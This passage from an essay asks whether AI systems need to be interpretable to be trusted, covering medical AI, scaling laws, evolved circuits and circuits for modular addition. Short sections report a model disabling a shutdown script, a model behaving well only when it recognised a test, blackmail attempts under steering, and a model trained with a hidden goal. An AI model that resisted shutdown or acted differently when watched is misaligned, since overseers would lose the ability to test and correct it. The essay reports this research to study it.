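Perhaps the designer doesn't need to know how the network works either. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should not demand explanations of how computer systems work when they don't demand them for medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and lithium has steadied patients' moods for decades although researchers are still unsure why. Doctors trust these drugs because patients who take them do better. London added that plausible theories about how a treatment works have often been wrong, so an explanation can give people unwarranted confidence. For a well-defined medical task, he would rather have good evidence that a system is accurate than an account of how it reaches its answers.

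A randomised trial can provide such evidence without any theory. If chance alone decides who receives the drug, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including causes that nobody has thought of. A large difference in outcomes is then very probably due to the drug.

Most tests of AI systems are weaker than this, because they compare a system's predictions with existing records. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues have described a project from the 1990s in which a program learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The records were accurate, but the hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A doctor who used the program to decide which patients to send home would have sent home some of those in most danger. More tests on the same records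 would not have revealed the problem, but the researchers noticed it because the program's conclusion was in the form of a readable rule.

This is a good reason to look inside a system. London could reply that a trial of the program in actual use would have exposed the mistake, but the trial would also have done some harm to the patients.

Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, questioned the demand for interpretability itself in "Against Interpretability" (2020). She argued that people use words like "interpretable" and "transparent" without a clear meaning, and that they usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. In her view, they should then ask whether they can achieve that purpose more directly. A bank, for example, can check for discrimination without examining the network's inner workings, by comparing how often its system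 refuses applicants who have similar finances but belong to different groups.

Her argument works well when people already know which problems to look for. The bank can check for discrimination because it has already thought of that risk. But nobody had thought to check whether a hospital program would treat asthma as a sign of lower risk, and explanations are particularly useful for finding problems that nobody has anticipated.

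Scientists use opaque models for a different purpose, which is to learn about the world. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) asks whether scientists who adopt such models give up understanding for accuracy. One of her cases is a model that predicts illnesses, including schizophrenia and severe diabetes, from patient information. She reports that it is both more accurate and more opaque than its competitors.

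Sullivan thinks that understanding is limited less by a model's opacity than by what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is about. The general features a model relies on matter more, in her view, than the details of its inner workings. The link is fairly strong for a model that detects skin cancer in photographs, because dermatologists know that cancer changes how a mole looks. It is weaker for a model that predicts schizophrenia from a patient's records, because perhaps nobody knows why those records should be informative. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, explains that Sullivan compares such models to the toy models of ordinary science. Until researchers strengthen the link, a model explains only how the phenomenon could come about.

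One difficulty is that researchers have to find out which general features the model relies on. A skin-cancer model might be responding to the rulers that doctors often place beside suspicious moles, and knowing dermatology wouldn't reveal that. Researchers might discover it by covering up the rulers, without examining any weights, but they would still be learning about the model. To explain why a patient is likely to fall ill, and not just predict it, they may have to learn a good deal about the model.

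Sullivan, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, accepts part of this. She argues that when a mistake would do more harm, people need both stronger outside evidence for a model and more transparency about its workings. Her position is about understanding illness with the help of a model, whereas Dyson's third law is about understanding the model itself. A doctor could therefore learn a lot about diabetes from a model that nobody understands, and the law would still hold.

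### Forecasts from scaling laws

AI developers themselves depend on a kind of prediction that involves almost no knowledge of mechanism. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the error of language models falls smoothly as the models get larger. If there is enough data and computing power, the error L depends on the number of weights N roughly as follows:

L ∝ N^(−0.076)

A model with ten times as many weights therefore has about 84% of the error, since 10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84. Regularities like this are called scaling laws. In 2023 OpenAI said that it had used one to predict the final error of its model GPT-4 from training runs that needed at most a ten-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4. Its engineers fitted a curve to the results of smaller models, which they could do without knowing what any weight in GPT-4 would do.

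Sailors could use tide tables to get out of a harbour before Newton explained the tides. Similarly, developers can use scaling laws to decide whether a larger model is worth the money without knowing why they hold. But scaling laws predict only the average error over a large amount of text, and two models with the same average error might differ in whether they can find a flaw in a bank's software. Scaling laws are also only curves fitted to past results, so they don't show where the fit will stop working.

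### Pragmatic interpretability

In late 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, a leading group in mechanistic interpretability, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would judge its work by practical results. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, but progress had been disappointing. The researchers now start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and choose a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that should track progress on the problem. They try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones only when the simple ones fail.

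The team had been persuaded by its own experience with sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's activity into features. The researchers spent much of 2024 on the technique and measured progress by how accurately the features reproduced the original activity. The accuracy improved, but they couldn't say how accurate the method had to be or what they could do with it once it was. They learned more by trying to use the features for practical tasks and comparing the results with simpler methods.

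A proxy task can test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. A prediction can also test understanding. Someone who claims to know why a model behaves a certain way should be able to name a small change to its instructions that will stop the behavior.

Google DeepMind used a prediction of this kind to investigate a worrying behaviour in its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving mathematics problems on a computer and had been told that asking for the next problem too soon would shut the machine down. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt to preserve itself. After reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers hypothesised instead that it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and that which instruction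 had priority was unclear to the model. When they stated in the instructions that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

This is a fairly pure case of instrumental understanding. The researchers explained one behaviour well enough to correct it without examining any weights. They did not show that Gemini would allow a shutdown in every other situation, but their hypothesis led to a prediction that could have failed.

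People may get better at the proxy task without getting better at the real one. DeepMind's researchers give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly states that it is about to lie. The detector might get a perfect score on a test full of such statements but miss every carefully planned deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply from another writer, objects more generally to judging interpretability tools by a chosen practical measure. Such measures may also discourage research whose uses nobody can yet foresee. Newton, for example, could hardly have justified his mechanics by listing its uses over the next ten years.

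Nanda's team don't ask others to give up more ambitious work. They call it one bet among several, and say they would welcome a complicated method that came out of it if the method did better on the tasks. Whether this position is fair to basic research depends on how soon that research would produce benefits, and the team openly prefer work that will produce them within about ten years.

### Systems that can recognise a test

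London's argument and pragmatic interpretability both assume that success in tests is a guide to success in use. If the tests are a random sample of the situations in which people will use a system, we can calculate how reliable a guide they are. A system that fails with probability p each time has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n independent tests. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, that is about 5%. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, we can be fairly confident that the system fails less than once in a thousand uses. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million, we would need about three million tests without a failure.

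None of this applies if the tests differ from ordinary use in ways that affect the system's behaviour. We learn little about how a car's brakes perform on ice from three million summer tests. The problem is worse when the system can detect the difference. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. Repeating the official test would have produced more good results. Researchers noticed the discrepancy when they measured the exhaust on ordinary roads.

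Language models can do something similar without being programmed to. Anthropic, another AI company, ran its existing tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to DeepMind's researchers, the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. An aspirin tablet, by contrast, has the same chemistry inside a trial and outside it, which is one reason doctors could rely on trials for so long without knowing how the drug worked.

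Supporters of practical understanding can reply that Anthropic's researchers discovered this and partly corrected for it, although they understood very little of the model. They compared the network's internal activity on two contrasting prompts and used the difference as a steering vector, a list of numbers they could subtract from the activity to make the model less likely to treat a situation as a test. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. People who worry that tests are misleading may therefore need some knowledge of a system's internals, but not necessarily a complete account.

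The reply is persuasive but limited. The 8% is harder to interpret because it describes an altered model, and the alteration might have caused some of the misbehaviour directly. DeepMind's researchers call this a core difficulty of such experiments. They also report that several other steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours the tests look for. Picking whichever vector produced the most misbehaviour would be a mistake, since the aim is to measure the rate, not to raise it. The safest conclusion is that the original 0% was not a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave in use. A later model might also recognise tests in a way that this vector doesn't affect, and researchers who had never learned how the recognition works would have trouble detecting this.

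### Using, repairing and certifying

How much understanding is enough depends on what a person wants to do. *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* mentions several philosophers who have tried to make this more precise. According to Carlos Zednik, whether a system is a black box depends on the question someone asks about it. Kathleen Creel distinguishes between not knowing a system's overall algorithm, not knowing how the code carries it out, and not knowing what happened on a particular run. An engineer looking for a hardware fault needs to know about the run and may not care about the algorithm.

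People who use a system for a routine job mostly need to know how often it makes mistakes in conditions like their own, and to notice when those conditions change. They can learn this by testing the system and keeping records. If mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, as when a program suggests the next word of an email, even rough figures are enough.

To repair a system, engineers need some idea of what to change. In Gemini's case, they had to change a sentence in the instructions. The bank with the dishonest clerk could correct its records and train a new network, and for that it would need to understand the training recipe. But retraining is slow and may alter other behaviour too. To remove one fault without changing anything else, engineers have to know which part of the network is responsible and how strongly it affects the others. Whether they can gain this partial understanding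 depends on Simon's ε.

The understanding needed for certification varies most, because certifiers can promise very different things. To certify that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses under given conditions, they need only enough tests and some assurance that the tests resemble those conditions and that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. No number of tests can establish that a system will never help anyone build a weapon, whatever they type. Certifying that would require a proof of that one property, an outside restriction that makes the act impossible, or an account of the network detailed enough to rule out every way it could happen.

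Nanda doesn't expect interpretability to supply the last of these. In 2025 he told Robert Wiblin that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking before companies deploy systems as capable as people. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that he can't see researchers understanding enough to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want. Dyson's pessimism has most force here. Medicines regulators avoid promising too much by approving a drug for a particular illness at a particular dose, but the makers of a general-purpose AI system can't list everything that people will use it for.

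## Evidence from evolved circuits, a microprocessor and small neural networks

Whether people can repair or certify a machine depends on how it works inside, and there is a general reason to expect trouble when nobody designed it. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram observes that engineers start with the behaviour they want and look for a system that produces it. To do this reliably, they have to keep to systems whose behaviour they can foresee. Nature is not restricted in this way, and neither is a computer search that tries many designs and keeps those that score well. Artificial evolution and neural network training are both searches of this kind. Engineered machines therefore come from a small part of the range of possible machines that is unusually easy to understand, while an evolved circuit or a trained network may come from anywhere in that range.

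This is a reason to expect strange designs, but people may still be able to understand them. Several researchers have, in effect, tested this by taking a small system apart to see how much of it they could understand.

### A circuit evolved on a chip

The best-known strange design came from Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how he used artificial evolution to configure a chip whose cells a computer can rewire at any time. The circuit had to tell apart two tones, of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second, by holding its output at a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. He also limited the circuit to 100 cells, each of which reacts in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times too fast for the task. Many people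 thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

A string of 1,800 bits specified each design. The search started with 50 random strings, none of which could do the task. A program loaded each design onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. The best design passed unchanged into the next generation. The program bred the other 49 from high-scoring parents, mixing the parents' strings and flipping two or three bits in each new one. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output, but by about generation 4,100 the best one worked perfectly. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

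He then looked for the cells that mattered by fixing their outputs at constant values and checking whether the circuit still worked. The circuit needed only 32 of its 100 cells. Some of those 32 had no connection that could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well without them. Fixing one of them disrupted the circuit severely, even though that cell's output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. The circuit was also sensitive to temperature, and when he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7%.

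Human designers deliberately avoid such effects by dividing a circuit into parts and restricting how the parts interact, which keeps Simon's ε, the strength of those interactions, close to zero. Thompson pointed out that to design his circuit on paper, someone would have had to consider the equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it. Evolution on a real chip requires no equations. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* adds that circuits evolved this way can exploit any stable feature of their surroundings, including features the experimenter never specified.

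Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to explain the circuit and found that it responded to the length of each pulse in the tone, which is 500 millionths of a second for the low tone and 50 millionths for the high one. Within 20 billionths of a second of the start of a pulse, almost all activity in the circuit stopped, and their measurements detected none for the rest of the pulse. But the output was correct within 200 billionths of a second of the pulse's end, so something had recorded the pulse's length while the circuit appeared inactive.

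They never found out what it was. A simulation of the circuit didn't work, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. Their best guess was that a stray electrical charge slowly built up or drained away during the pulse. They did explain most of the rest. When a pulse ends, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and two other parts turn the difference into a steady output. The unexplained cells lie on or beside the path of these signals and affect their timing. An engineer would worry most that the circuit might suddenly fail after working for months. Thompson and Layzell concluded that this was very unlikely, because every pulse resets the circuit to the same state.

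Thompson's colleague Inman Harvey went further than this evidence allows when he told Discover that people can't analyse how evolved robots work. Thompson and Layzell analysed most of a very odd circuit, and a small physical effect, not complexity, kept them from explaining the rest. The chip still counts against the view that only intelligent machines are hard to understand, because Thompson could not fully explain it even though it has just 32 working cells and no intelligence.

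### Sorting programs that nobody could explain

The computer scientist Danny Hillis met the same problem in programs, where there are no stray charges to complicate it. In work published in 1990, he evolved sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons that put numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers in two places and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For three numbers, it is enough to compare the first and second, then the second and third, then the first and second again. It is easy to see why this works, because the first two steps move the largest number to the end and the third orders the other two. Hillis's best network for 16 numbers needed 61 comparisons, one more than the best human design.

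In his later book *The Pattern on the Stone*, Hillis wrote that he had carefully examined the instructions of his evolved sorting programs and did not understand them. He had no explanation simpler than the instructions themselves, and he thought there might not be one. This shows only that one expert looked for a simpler explanation and did not find it. If none exists, von Neumann's conjecture that a complicated thing may be its own simplest description holds for some quite short programs.

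People can still be certain that a sorting network works. Mathematicians have proved that a network which sorts every list of 0s and 1s also sorts every list of numbers. With 16 places there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 lists of 0s and 1s, and a computer can try them all in a moment. This proves the network correct without requiring anyone to understand its method, so Dyson's choice between faith and proof depends here on the number of cases being small, not on understanding.

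### A chip that engineers understand

Hillis's failure to find an explanation could mean either that there was none or that he had missed it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this ambiguity in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by studying a machine whose design is fully known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with 3,510 transistors, running three video games, and analysed it with the methods neuroscientists use on brains.

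One of these methods is to damage a part and see which behaviour suffers. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn. In 1,565 cases nothing happened, and in 1,560 cases none of the games would start. The other transistors affected only one or two of the games. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong helps to carry out some elementary operation that the other games don't use, but a neuroscientist might conclude from the experiment that it was specialised for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, which revealed just as little about their function. Their statistical methods detected a few real signals, such as the processor's clock, but not the processor's organisation into units that store numbers, do arithmetic and decode instructions.

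Engineers can explain the processor to students in a term, but the methods failed to find that explanation. When the same methods fail on a brain or a neural network, their failure therefore doesn't show that no explanation exists. A researcher who fed the chip one instruction at a time would probably have learned more than one who watched it run whole games, which suggests that the fault lay in the choice of experiment and not in the chip. The study doesn't establish that brains or trained networks have an explanation like the processor's, since human engineers had given the processor separable parts.

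### Addition on a circle

Small trained networks are a better test, because their makers don't know in advance how the networks work but can check a proposed explanation on every possible input. Researchers have studied modular addition the most. In this task, the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Hours on a clock work this way, with 12 as the fixed number, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1.

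In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. The network learned from 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible input pairs and eventually gave the right answer for nearly all the rest. It received the inputs as 113 different symbols, and nothing in its design or data marked them as numbers.

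The network solves the problem by turning each number into an angle. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. One of the frequencies the network learned is 14, meaning that counting from 0 to 113 goes round a circle 14 times. Each unit is therefore 14/113 of a turn, or about 44.6°, so 50 comes to six full turns plus 70.1°, and 80 to nine plus 328.1°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine.

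It then adds the angles. 70.1° + 328.1° is a full turn plus 38.2°. Since the network has only cosines and sines to work with, it uses the rule that students learn in trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

In this case, 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.79, which is the cosine of 38.2°. A similar rule gives the sine.

To read off the answer, the network gives every number from 0 to 112 a score, the cosine of the difference between that number's angle and 38.2°. The number 17 comes to two full turns plus 38.2°, so it scores 1, the maximum. But 25 comes to 35.0° after its full turns, and it scores 0.998. With one frequency, a tiny error could change the answer. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. The number 17 gets 1 from each of them and 5 in total. If all five count equally, 25 gets

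0.998 − 0.990 + 0.819 + 0.986 − 0.418 ≈ 1.40

Two numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on some of the others.

Nanda and colleagues supported this account by altering the network. In its main layer, 433 of the 512 units each closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. Replacing those units' activity with the formula raised the network's error by only 3% and didn't change its accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the error substantially, and removing everything else lowered the error by 70%. They also found that a formula with five adjustable numbers, one for each frequency, reproduced 95% of the variation in the network's outputs and had a lower error than the network.

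Knowing how the network worked also let the researchers detect learning that its test results didn't show. As in other cases of grokking, the network at first seemed only to have memorised its examples. By measuring how well it would do using only the five frequencies, the researchers found that it built the circular method gradually between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass through the data, while it still performed poorly on new pairs. Its performance jumped only afterwards, when training removed the memorised answers. However, the researchers couldn't have predicted when the jump would come.

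This refutes the idea that training always produces something incomprehensible, but it doesn't refute Dyson's claim, because nobody would call the network intelligent. The task also made analysis easier, because each input has a single, exact right answer and the waves the researchers found inside the network belong to an already familiar branch of mathematics. Even so, Nanda and colleagues reported that the analysis took a great deal of manual effort.

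### Similar networks, different methods

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that no single explanation of this kind covers every network that learns the task. They call the method described above the "clock". It requires multiplying signals together. A transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, which controls how much each input contributes to the result. When they fixed the attention so that every input always contributed equally, the network still learned to add perfectly (modulo 59), but by a different method.

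They call the other method the pizza. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The point halfway between them lies on a line through the centre at 15°. The numbers 5 and 8 also add up to 1 o'clock, and their halfway point lies on the same line. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can average the two points and find the line closest to the result. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

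Unlike the clock method, this method cannot distinguish the sums of pairs that lie opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their halfway point at the centre, although their sums differ. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause the same trouble. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are nearly opposite. It answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in this network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the outputs and the clock formula for about 75%.

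Nobody had described the pizza method before researchers found it in a trained network, so in this case a search produced something unfamiliar that people could still understand. Zhong and colleagues' other results are less encouraging. Only 34% of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clear circles, as did only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future work. Their cut-off was strict, so some of these networks may have been nearly circular. Still, an explanation of one network might not fit the next, even if both had perfect scores on the same task.

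McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the differences are more superficial than they look. They compare the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first fact limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Similarly, each frequency in a network limits the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and only the right answer is in every group. In the example above, frequency 14 puts 17 and 25 in the same group, and frequency 35 separates them. Clocks and pizzas calculate the groups differently, but both then identify the answer as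 the number that the groups have in common.

McCracken and colleagues trained networks of both kinds, and simpler ones without attention, with one to four layers. In a large share of these networks, they could replace the activity of the units with combinations of simple waves without losing any accuracy. Their account is compatible with Zhong's because the two describe the networks at different levels. McCracken's more general account is enough to explain why the networks succeed, but anyone who wants to know which inputs a particular network is most likely to get wrong still has to find out whether it uses the pizza algorithm.

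A network with one layer and a fixed code for its inputs learns all 56 possible frequencies for 113 numbers. If its designers add a layer or let it learn its own code, it learns only a few. McCracken and colleagues don't know why, or how many units each frequency needs. They point out that these questions remain open for a piece of mathematics that people have understood for some 1,500 years.

Three years after Nanda and colleagues explained one network, researchers are still working on the theory of this task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to the random weights that a network starts with, so two networks trained the same way can end up with different frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network built from such waves, with frequencies fixed in advance and random starting points on the circle, gives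 the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of units grows. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) defines a measure of how far a network's features depend only on the sum of the two inputs, which researchers can use to follow the network's progress during training.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a network an explanation covers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest using the explanation to prove that the network performs well. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is, without understanding it, by running it on every possible input, but this takes an enormous amount of computing. Someone who knows how the network works can skip most of the cases, so a good explanation should make the proof shorter.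 If the explanation is wrong or leaves something out, the short proof will guarantee a lower accuracy than the network actually has.

They tried this on 151 small transformers that each read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. The networks find the largest number by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 42 gets nearly 12 times as much as 40.

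There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Testing them all takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and proves the true accuracy, which averages 99.92%. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network's calculation has separate parts. If the network is right whenever its input contains only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on mixtures of those inputs. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. The shortest proofs use everything the researchers had learned about how attention grows with the size of a number. They take about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guarantees only 70.2%, and some guarantee almost nothing.

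These figures are useful because they don't depend on how persuasive an explanation sounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading explanations found by other means, since it tests accuracy and simplicity together. But proof length is only a rough measure of understanding. A computer checks these proofs, so a short one may still be hard for a person to follow. A proof may also be long only because nobody has thought of a better strategy. And the measure covers only properties that someone can state exactly, which include returning the largest number but not giving good advice.

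The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found was noise. They could describe each of several parts of a network almost perfectly with a simple pattern, leaving a small remainder with no apparent structure. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which these remainders all push the result in the same direction. Suppose a calculation multiplies 100 quantities, and an explanation gives each to within 10%. If every estimate is 10% too high, the result is too large by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, they mostly cancel, and the result is usually within a factor of ten of the truth. In real networks the errors don't seem to build up much, but proving this requires a reason why they don't. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no reason short enough for a person to understand.

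If they are right, this would be the best evidence for something like Dyson's law, because it would come from the structure of trained networks rather than from an analogy. But it would apply only to proofs. An engineer who accepted strong evidence instead of proof could measure how much the errors usually cancel. Gross and colleagues themselves suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case.

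### How fast the work grows

All these systems are tiny, so the dispute depends on how fast the work of explaining a system grows with its size. Nanda's network has roughly 226,000 weights, and a language model with 100 billion has about 440,000 times as many. Suppose one person could explain the small network in a month. If the work grew in proportion to the number of weights, explaining the language model would take one person 37,000 years, or a thousand people 37 years. If it grew with the square of the number of weights, it would take one person 16 billion years. If it grew only with the square root, it would take one person 55 years.

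Some of the evidence suggests that explanations grow slowly as tasks get larger. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs increases only with the logarithm of the number it divides by. By their formula, when that number is 113, four random frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer beats every wrong one by 10% of its score. Twelve are enough when the number is a million. In Gross's task, going from four numbers to five makes the exhaustive proof about 80 times as long, but makes the proof that uses the network's structure only about 1.6 times as long. Researchers may also be able to reuse an explanation of one network in explaining another. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a network that works out the values of variables before adding them, and reports that one of the network's units matches the known theory of modular addition almost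 perfectly. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), other researchers have observed similar waves in large language models doing arithmetic.

Other evidence suggests that larger networks are harder to understand. Zhong and colleagues found fewer recognisable methods in deeper networks, and the errors that Gross and colleagues could not rule out multiply with each additional part. Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

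To settle the question, researchers would have to explain a series of increasingly large networks to the same standard and record how much work each one took. The standard could be a proof that guarantees 95% accuracy, or formulas that can replace 85% of the units without making the network worse. The larger networks would also have to do more kinds of task. Networks that only added larger and larger numbers might be easy to explain at any size, but explaining them would not help us understand intelligence. If the work per task fell as the networks took on more tasks, because the same circuits kept recurring, then today's networks would be hard to understand mostly because they are unfamiliar. If the work per task kept rising, because every new task changed how the old ones worked, Dyson's law could be true in practice even if each small network was easy to explain.

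## Whether greater capability makes a system harder to interpret

The common assumption that a system gets harder to understand as it gets more capable combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that the most accurate model for a task is usually opaque. The second is that making a particular model more interpretable makes it perform worse. The third is that more capable models are less interpretable than weaker ones. For example, if a hospital's best model is opaque only because nobody has looked for an interpretable one that does as well, the hospital might be able to gain interpretability without losing performance, though someone would have to do the search.

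Dyson's law is stronger than any of these claims. An interpretable system that performed slightly worse than the best opaque one would be consistent with a trade-off between capability and interpretability, but it would refute Dyson's law if it were intelligent. A steep trade-off would still help Dyson's case in practice, because developers who compete on performance would keep building systems that nobody understands.

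### Accuracy in tables of data

The statistician Leo Breiman described the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001). He compared decision trees with random forests, which he had developed. A decision tree is a short series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 60, that a person can follow from top to bottom. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, each built on a random sample of the data. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He concluded that accuracy generally requires more complex methods.

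His results suggest that the size of the trade-off depends on the task. On handwritten digits, a forest cut the tree's error rate from 17.1% to 6.2%. On medical records for predicting diabetes, it cut the rate only from 25.3% to 24.2%, so a doctor who preferred the tree would have lost little accuracy.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started an explainable AI research programme from the same idea. Its 2016 announcement included a chart on which deep learning ranked highest for performance and lowest for explainability, with decision trees at the opposite end. The programme aimed to develop models that were easier to explain but still performed well.

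Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejected this view in "Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead" (2019). She pointed out that DARPA's chart had no units and no data behind it. She also thought it unfair to compare the latest neural networks with a 1984 method for growing decision trees.

Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its maker keeps the formula secret, which may draw on more than 130 facts about a person. Rudin and her colleagues had a computer search records from Broward County, Florida, for the best short list of rules for predicting arrests. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone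 with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence, though. COMPAS is opaque because its owner won't publish it, and nobody outside the company can say how complicated it is. Both methods also got about one case in three wrong. The comparison would mean little if a more complicated model could do much better, but researchers who tried such models on the same records gained almost no accuracy. Rudin's argument doesn't depend on COMPAS alone. Caruana and his colleagues, who had discovered the problem with asthma in the pneumonia records, later built an interpretable model that predicted deaths from pneumonia slightly better than a random forest.

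Rudin also makes a general argument, based on another of Breiman's observations. If an analyst has 30 facts about each case and wants an equation that uses five of them, there are 142,506 possible sets of five, and many of the resulting equations will fit the data almost equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Rudin reasons that if a great many different models are almost equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple.

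Suppose that a fraction q of all possible models comes close to the best accuracy, and that each of m simple models is as likely to do so as any other model. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one simple model does well is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If one model in 1,000 comes close to the best (q = 1/1,000) and m = 5,000, this probability is more than 99%. If only one in a billion does, with the same m, the probability is about one in 200,000.

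Noise tends to make q large. Whether the police arrest someone depends on many unrecorded events, so even an ideal model makes many mistakes, and small differences between models hardly affect their scores. Tables of data also tend to contain facts that somebody selected because they matter, such as age and previous offences.

Language is different in both respects. A program that reads text receives a string of characters and has to work out what they are about. The next word also often depends on facts that a well-informed reader would know, so a model can keep improving as it learns more of them. The assumption that simple models are as likely to succeed as others then fails. Short programs can't hold all the facts about balloons, clowns and everything else that Lillicrap and Kording had in mind, so they may all do badly.

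A good language model could be long but interpretable, like a telephone directory, but nobody has written one. Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, says in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that people can train a network to translate text much better than any program they could have written.

Rudin expects interpretable models to succeed beyond tabular data. She and her colleagues trained a network that identifies birds by finding parts of a photograph that resemble parts of earlier photographs. It was about as accurate as comparable ordinary networks. The user can see which parts the network matched, but an ordinary opaque network calculates how similar they are, so the explanation is only partial.

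### Chess and the bitter lesson

Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" gives a historical reason to expect opaque systems to do best at complicated tasks. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first wrote programs that built in human knowledge of the subject. These programs improved for a time, but then progress slowed, and general methods that could use more computing power overtook them. In the 1970s, for instance, statistical methods beat speech recognition programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should build in only methods that let a machine discover those contents for itself.

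His lesson is about human knowledge, however, not interpretability. He named search and learning as two general methods that keep improving with more computing power. Learning is the one that produces opaque systems. People can understand search very well, and the designers of Deep Blue, one of his examples, could explain how it worked.

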